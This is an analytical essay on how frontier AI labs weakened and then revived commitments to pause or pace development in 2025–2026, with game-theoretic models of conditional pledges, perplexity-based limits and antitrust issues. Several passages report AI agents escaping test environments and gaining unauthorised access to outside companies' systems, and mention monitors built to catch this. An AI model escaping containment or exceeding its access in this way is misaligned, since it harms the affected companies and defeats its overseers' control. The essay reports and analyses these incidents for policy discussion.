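By Karnofsky's account, the old policy worked when its targets were achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and many busy departments cooperated on them because of the policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the capabilities covered by later tiers within two years, and the company would then have had to protect those models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic notes that RAND, a research organisation, describes its own highest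 security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirements in time without a pause that might last for years.

He also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and similar weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

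A promise to pause can also distort the tests meant to trigger it, because a company that must stop once it declares a capability dangerous has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications, and it is plausible. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which it could replace a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing that level would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. Two weeks after the announcement, it replaced the policy. The timing supports Karnofsky's point about incentives, but it also fits the criticism that the company dropped a rule because it was about to apply.

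Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasized competition more. He told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Both men have an interest in the company's success. Karnofsky is an employee and is married to one of its founders.

### What the critics object to

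Several of the sharpest critics agree that the old policy was unworkable but object that Anthropic had let people believe in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When someone complained that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it.

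Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. He also thinks less of the approach, because it depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of people who made plans based on that impression. He adds that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been consistent, so their dispute is mainly about what other employees said.

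Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still counts it as a broken promise, and expects it to make other labs less willing to make sacrifices for safety and agreements between labs and governments harder to reach. He concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is too strong, since Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but the promise adds little because those protections were already in place.

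Williams and Freund regret that a pause will no longer serve as a signal to governments. A lab that stopped work at great expense to itself would have shown that it took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which a lab calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies continuing will not have the same effect. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also think it should lobby harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work.

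They still ended up fairly positive about the new policy. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and if it had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Some sceptics predicted in 2024 that labs would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. They argued that AI companies depend on investors and cloud providers who expect a return, so a lab that held back a profitable model would lose the money and computing power it needed to compete. This has proved a good prediction about promises to pause, but it fits less well with the protections that Anthropic built and kept, or with its refusal of the Defense Department's terms in the same week.

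### A cascade, a dilemma or a lesson learned

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated promises to pause at specified danger levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public documents. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

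The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes well-known advocates such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The grades partly reflect their priorities. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. But readers can check whether a company has weakened a written promise by comparing the old text with the new, and Anthropic's texts support the reviewers' judgment.

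The sequence of changes is weak evidence of a cascade. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025, but Anthropic did not drop its promise until February 2026. The labs may also have drawn on the same advice, since METR had recommended escape clauses to developers in 2023. A lab that kept its promise until Anthropic dropped its own, and then withdrew it citing Anthropic, would be better evidence.

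A common shock only partly explains why the labs withdrew their promises. Anthropic had already broadened its escape clause before the US presidential election. It lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for version 3.0, but Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which a lab that pauses alone falls behind and the least careful developers set the pace. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma. As a lab in that position should, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Williams and Freund, however, think its lobbying falls short of what its argument implies.

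Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, but his reasoning in effect describes one. He accepts that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could rely on the rest of the industry to do the same, but he finds that implausible.

Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 also showed that tests could fail for months to settle whether a model was dangerous, and that later security standards might be impossible for one company to meet alone. That was a good reason to rewrite the tests and the standards, but Anthropic needed the argument about its rivals to justify dropping its promise to stop if more realistic safeguards also fell short.

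Preference falsification and decoupling have less support. Employees described the policy as binding both in public and in conversation with a critic, though they had reason to reassure the critic. The policy also led Anthropic to adopt protections that it kept after dropping the pledge. Most likely, Anthropic realised that it might soon have to pause or break its word, and competition made it unwilling to pause.

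## A rapid shift towards caution: the labs' calls for a slowdown in 2026

A lab that privately wants to slow down may keep quiet while its rivals race, then speak up once enough of them have. Restraint can spread through an industry the same way defection does. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development because it did not expect its rivals to pause too. Less than seven months later, the heads of Anthropic and three of its competitors backed a slower pace on the same Saturday.

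### From one company's proposal to an open letter

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that safety research could keep up. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the company's new code, and Anthropic thought AI might be approaching recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors.

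Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It conceded that one lab could stop immediately on its own, but said this would achieve much less because another company would take the lead. Verification would also be difficult, since a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

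On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. A week later, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and says that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

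Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. The next day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter was therefore hardly an employee revolt against management.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the careful wording explains much of the support. The letter asks for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, without asking anyone to slow down yet. It uses the word "pacing" instead of "pause" and doesn't specify how bad the dangers could be. People who disagreed about all of this could still sign, so a signature reveals less about what the signer wants. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they did not want a pause.

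### What the signatures reveal

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that evening. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

Mowshowitz reproduces a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The estimate uses slightly later signature counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn. At Anthropic's rate, about 1,000 Google employees would have signed.

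The anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total, may come from people who wanted a way to slow AI down but feared the consequences of saying so. That would fit Kuran's theory, though it is odd that so many hid their names when the two companies with the most signatories supported the letter. Some may have signed before they knew about that support. Others may have been more worried about online abuse or a future employer than about their current one.

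The differences between employers are even harder to interpret. Anthropic may attract people who worry about AI, or its staff may have felt safer signing a letter that their chief executive had signed. A few may have felt pressure to sign, which would be preference falsification in the other direction. As with Costco's defence of its diversity programme, a statement is better evidence of conviction when it goes against the prevailing pressure. Each of the 253 signatures from Google and Meta may be stronger evidence than each of the 533 from Anthropic, because Mowshowitz names only OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsing the letter. He also notes that xAI, which had become part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Its absence doesn't show what its staff believed, since about 96% of employees at the three companies in the estimate didn't sign either.

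The letter probably did more to inform the labs about one another than to reveal anyone's secret. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government became involved. When Google and OpenAI workers urged their employers in February to refuse the Defense Department's terms, executives could learn only what employees would support. Some of the people who run the labs signed this letter, so their rivals also learned something about the decision-makers.

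### Two companies pause some of their training

OpenAI was the first to slow down. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

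On 7 August OpenAI had also concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. In practice it stopped many tasks involving Astra and let others continue under stricter security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a lab slowing a model because of cyber risks. After a brief delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

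OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review at Anthropic, which found that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a monitor to catch similar behaviour. By 31 August most of this training had resumed.

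The OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon wondered publicly whether the letter had caused the pauses. The timing counts against this for OpenAI. The company says it stopped some work immediately after the breach, and Altman had described a partial halt in a podcast by the day after the letter came out. Anthropic had begun to change course even earlier. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each company seems to have reacted mainly to problems in its own systems.

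Both companies also chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Nine hours on 12 September

More people inside the labs issued public warnings the following week. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter under his own name, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed the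 company was trying its best.

That Saturday, the heads of four labs took much the same position in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

| Eastern time | Who | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published an essay arguing that labs must slow the pace of AI development |
| 11:00 | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right" |
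| 12:30 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" |
| 19:00 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his position. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's had been, could take over computers across the internet.

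His proposal was milder than the headlines suggested. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting" and that progress would still seem fast. The only step Anthropic promised to take unilaterally was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Altman said OpenAI would do too. Limits on the rate of progress would require agreement among the labs and, for some kinds of coordination, help from the government. None of the four men promised that day to slow his own company by a stated amount.

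### A cascade, a shock or a strategy

The order of the statements resembles a threshold cascade. Amodei spoke first, and the other three all referred to him or his essay, so he clearly influenced when they spoke. It is less clear that he changed their minds. Altman had already told reporters on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. The day before the essay appeared, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

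Musk's endorsement looks like the biggest change. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But the idea was not new to Musk, who signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

The series of breaches was the obvious common shock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models reaching beyond their test environments, while Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had not. If each lab had reacted only to its own failures, Meta should have joined OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September, and the other two should have stayed out. Instead, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI joined and Meta didn't, which suggests that the labs influenced one another.

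This is weak evidence because there are only five labs, and a breach at one is also news to the others. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. A lab that took this advice would be responding to the incident, regardless of what OpenAI said about slowing down.

Coxon's resignation may also have had some effect. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the consensus formed after it, but the timing alone doesn't show that the resignation caused it. Every lab also had a reason to sound responsible before Congress acted. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. But the election can't explain everything,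 because Anthropic had already called in June for an option to pause.

Labs also faced some pressure against caution. A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A lab leader who supported a slowdown therefore risked annoying the administration while pleasing much of the public, Congress and his own researchers. In late 2024, by contrast, an investor's newsletter had warned technology companies against appearing to oppose faster progress.

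This change in incentives could have led some leaders to voice caution they had been hiding, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Amodei describes changing his mind. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them, and that events over the past few months had convinced him. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the breaches. If that is right, some staff were cautious all along, but the executives probably became cautious later.

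David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, suspected that the labs' calls for a slowdown were strategic. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that served the labs' own interests, for instance by burdening smaller competitors. He suggested an "election-season psyop" as the other possibility.

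Some of the labs' conduct supports his suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Berkowitz also suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training, which they would not have needed to do if they wanted only favourable rules.

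Sacks's test is better at identifying sincere labs than insincere ones. A lab that slows down alone gives good evidence that it means what it says, but a lab that doesn't might be insincere, or it might be in a prisoner's dilemma, sincerely wanting a slowdown but unwilling to fall behind.

Threshold models also show how four labs can agree so quickly and still do nothing. In a hypothetical case, one lab will endorse a slowdown on its own, and the other three will endorse it once one, two and three labs respectively have done so, so all four soon endorse it. But if each lab will actually slow down only after the other three have, none will start. If all four somehow slowed down together, none would have a reason to speed up again, so the same labs with the same preferences could remain in either state, with all of them slowed down or none.

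The lab leaders' statements on 12 September probably had more than one cause. The breaches and the speed of progress had been pushing the labs towards caution for weeks, and Amodei's essay gave their leaders an occasion to say so together. If so, the cascade changed what the leaders said in public more than what they believed.

### A new pledge in Washington

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name that Trump now prefers for AI. Their signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the Biden administration's commitments in 2023, did not sign.

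Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
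4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

The accord's outside auditor and board committee go beyond what companies promised in 2023, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Basu, the message to the labs was to press ahead. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei and Sacks disagreed about slowing down, but they could both welcome the accord because it left that question open.

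The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House published a timetable that it had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
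| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent board members to meet and check that the company is complying |

These dates make some failures easy to spot, as the deadline in the Seoul commitments did. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has done anything useful, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, and the timetable, like the accord itself, is voluntary.

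The accord covers only American companies. Amodei's essay had also urged democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, he considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, and harder still to get a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

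### How much the labs slowed down

A week after the essay, the race seemed to be continuing. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (2026), a Chinese article whose title calls the slowdown empty talk, reported signs that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all testing their next models. These signs were mostly leaks and guesses. One was an unusually strong model that appeared on a public testing site under another Google model's name. The signs were also weak evidence of the labs' intentions, because a model that is ready for testing in mid-September has already been through most of its training. A lab could have started to slow down that week and still had a model to release.

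Better evidence came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. The delay did not affect models already available to customers.

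The summer's pauses followed accidents, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security or safety incident caused this delay. Anthropic also acted without waiting for its rivals, although in June it had said its willingness to slow down or pause depended on theirs. By Sacks's standard, this is a point in its favour.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. He also wrote that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab waited six weeks and the Chinese labs didn't, the American labs would lose 12% to 23% of a lead that size.

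Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because they don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November or how much it improved its existing models in the meantime. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look both careful and competitive. The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, since those 100 people could otherwise have worked on the next model.

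Anthropic appears to be the only one of the four labs to have announced a delay of this kind since 12 September. OpenAI's two-week pause came before the essay, and in August it gave no date for restarting its largest run. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have endorsed slower development but have not said how much they will slow down. A decision by one of them to postpone a comparable run, citing Anthropic's delay as the reason, would be much better evidence of a cascade towards restraint than the four statements in September.

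## Pledges that take effect only when enough others join

If every lab waits for its rivals to slow down first, none of them will slow down. An assurance contract is one way out of this deadlock. Each party promises to act if enough others make the same promise, and until then nobody has to act. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project raises its full target. The equivalent among companies is a conditional pledge, which takes effect only once a stated number or set of others has made it too.

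Governments have long used the same device. Many treaties have a minimum-participation rule, under which they enter into force only after enough states have ratified them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to cut greenhouse gases, needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, the largest emitter with about 36% of those emissions, pulled out in 2001. The remaining countries could then reach 55% only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February without the United States.

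The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter rule. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The negotiators were strict for a reason, since a test ban that left out a nuclear power might have achieved little. Labs choosing a threshold for a pause would face the same trade-off, because requiring more labs to join would make the pause more effective but less likely to begin.

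### Five labs consider a pause

In this invented example, each of five labs gains 7 if all of them pause, and loses 8 if it pauses while any other carries on. A lab that doesn't pause gets 0. Let p be the chance that all four others pause. An ordinary pledge is worth keeping if

7p − 8(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 8/15, or about 53%.

If the others decide independently and each is 90% likely to pause, p is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and pausing is worthwhile. If each is 80% likely to pause, p is only 41%, which is too low. A lab could therefore want the pause, believe each rival is 80% likely to join, and still have good reason to refuse. If the rivals' decisions all depended on a single event, however, an 80% chance for each could also mean an 80% chance that all four pause, which would be enough.

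Under a conditional pledge, no lab has to pause until all five have signed. If one refuses, the others don't pause, and each gets 0 instead of losing 8. With p at 41%, a lab can expect to gain 2.9 by signing a conditional pledge but to lose 1.9 by keeping an ordinary one, so signing is worthwhile even if the pledge will probably fail.

So far, a lab that continued gained nothing when its rivals paused. Now suppose a lab can secretly continue while the other four pause, and doing so is worth 12 to it.

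| What the lab does | All four others join | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary pledge | 7 | −8 |
| Signs a conditional pledge and keeps it | 7 | 0 |
| Signs a conditional pledge and secretly carries on | 12 | 0 |
| Openly refuses | 0 | 0 |

The condition protects a lab from pausing alone because others refused to sign, but it doesn't remove the extra 5 that a lab can gain by cheating. When the labs can't check on one another, a lab that pauses still loses 8 if any other signatory is lying, so it again needs to be more than 53% sure that all four others will pause.

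Verification makes cheating less tempting. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability d before it gains anything, and the pause then ends, leaving the cheater with 0. The expected payoff from cheating is 12(1 − d), which is less than the 7 from honesty if d is above 5/12, or about 42%. Inspections can therefore miss many violations and still make honesty the better choice, as long as they catch the rest early.

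Like a conditional pledge, an escape clause depends on what rivals do, but it releases a lab from a promise it has already made. One careless competitor can be enough to trigger the clause, so labs usually end up unrestrained, and the careless lab has no reason to improve. A conditional pledge also fails if a required lab refuses to sign, but each lab knows that its own signature could bring the others' promises into force.

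### Proposals for AI labs and their researchers

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei also said he would prefer a slower pace, but that foreign rivals were building the same technology. Neither man named a date, a test or a list of companies, so a rival that wanted to accept would not have known what it was agreeing to.

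Anthropic was more specific in June. It said a credible pause must set out "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", according to an article in Lawfare. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would also have to stop under the same conditions.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. The developer of the failed model would pause some of its work, and the others would pause related work once they learned of the failure. They would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

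The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, the developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. This version is the closest to a conditional pledge. The third adds a single auditor who tests every participant's models. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

Under the labs' safety frameworks, the first lab to find a dangerous capability has to stop while its rivals continue. A shared trigger removes that disadvantage, but a lab that has fallen behind might then welcome a failed test, because the resulting pause would also stop the leader. The leader would want to avoid a failed test. This is a good reason to prefer the third version to the second, since an auditor has less to gain from the result than either lab.

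*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, applies the idea to individuals. Researchers would pledge to leave capability work for some number of months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs made the same pledge. The aim is to slow the race temporarily and draw public and government attention. The post is an early proposal meant to find out what terms researchers could accept.

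A threshold among thousands of researchers is less fragile than one among five labs, because no single person's refusal would matter much. It could also help people who are afraid to speak up alone at their company, especially if the organisers kept names secret until enough had signed. But most of the labs' employees did not sign July's open letter, and leaving work for months is a far greater sacrifice. A walkout might also slow the labs less than it once would have, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code.

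### Finding a limit that labs can measure

Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, could serve as a trigger. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

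Models process text in pieces known as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A lower score is better. Many researchers refer instead to pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of this score, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

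Altman and Brockman endorsed the approach eight days later. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Under their proposal, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

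Anthropic's reply came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
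| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

Kaplan has three objections to a limit based on pretraining loss. First, pretraining loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a lab could change its training in ways that worsen the score without making the model weaker. Third, labs with a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

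OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, they might have held back GPT-4.5 while allowing nearly all the progress OpenAI made before GPT-5.3. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so a limit would restrict more now than it would have two years ago.

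Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different labs are hard to compare, partly because the labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, giving it the same probability. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. The other divides it into 80 tokens, so its perplexity is 8^(100/80), or about 13.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but scores could still differ if labs tested on different text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

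They are more concerned about gaming. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one without reading the lab's training methods and data. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating if a lab has changed its training for other reasons.

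They also warn that labs would keep inventing better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. A lab that later broke the agreement could use these methods all at once and catch up quickly. In the five-lab example, the reward for cheating would therefore grow as the pause went on. If it rose from 12 to 20, inspectors would have to catch 65% of cheats instead of 42%.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, even if it is temporary and incomplete, because it would slow development and the labs could improve the standard later. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of the danger, but the last two are much harder to express as a number that rivals would accept.

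The two companies did reciprocate to some extent. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Twelve days later, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's. Sharing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but a conditional pledge would require the same kind of matching step.

### Antitrust law

A precise pledge is easier to enforce, but it also looks more like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Another Lawfare article explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. It treats coordinated pausing as a hard case. The earlier Lawfare article warns that a pause might look like a detailed agreement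 between direct competitors about when to release products.

Safety may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would lead to dangerous work. A lab could reply that a pause until safeguards exist is closer to a product standard, which courts treat more leniently, than to a ban on bidding.

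On 18 September, six days after the heads of four labs endorsed a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

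The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). American law similarly generally allows companies to watch and match one another as long as they have no agreement. Labs that slow down separately are safer in court, but each risks being the only one to do so. Conditional pledges remove that risk by making the labs' promises depend on one another, but labs that make such pledges have probably made an agreement.

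The law can discourage cooperation even if the labs would win in court. Just Security reports that company lawyers are unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. Antitrust threats also helped drive large banks out of their climate alliance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked federal regulators to state which kinds of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity are lawful. Such guidance can more easily protect sharing information about an attack than a joint decision to delay products.

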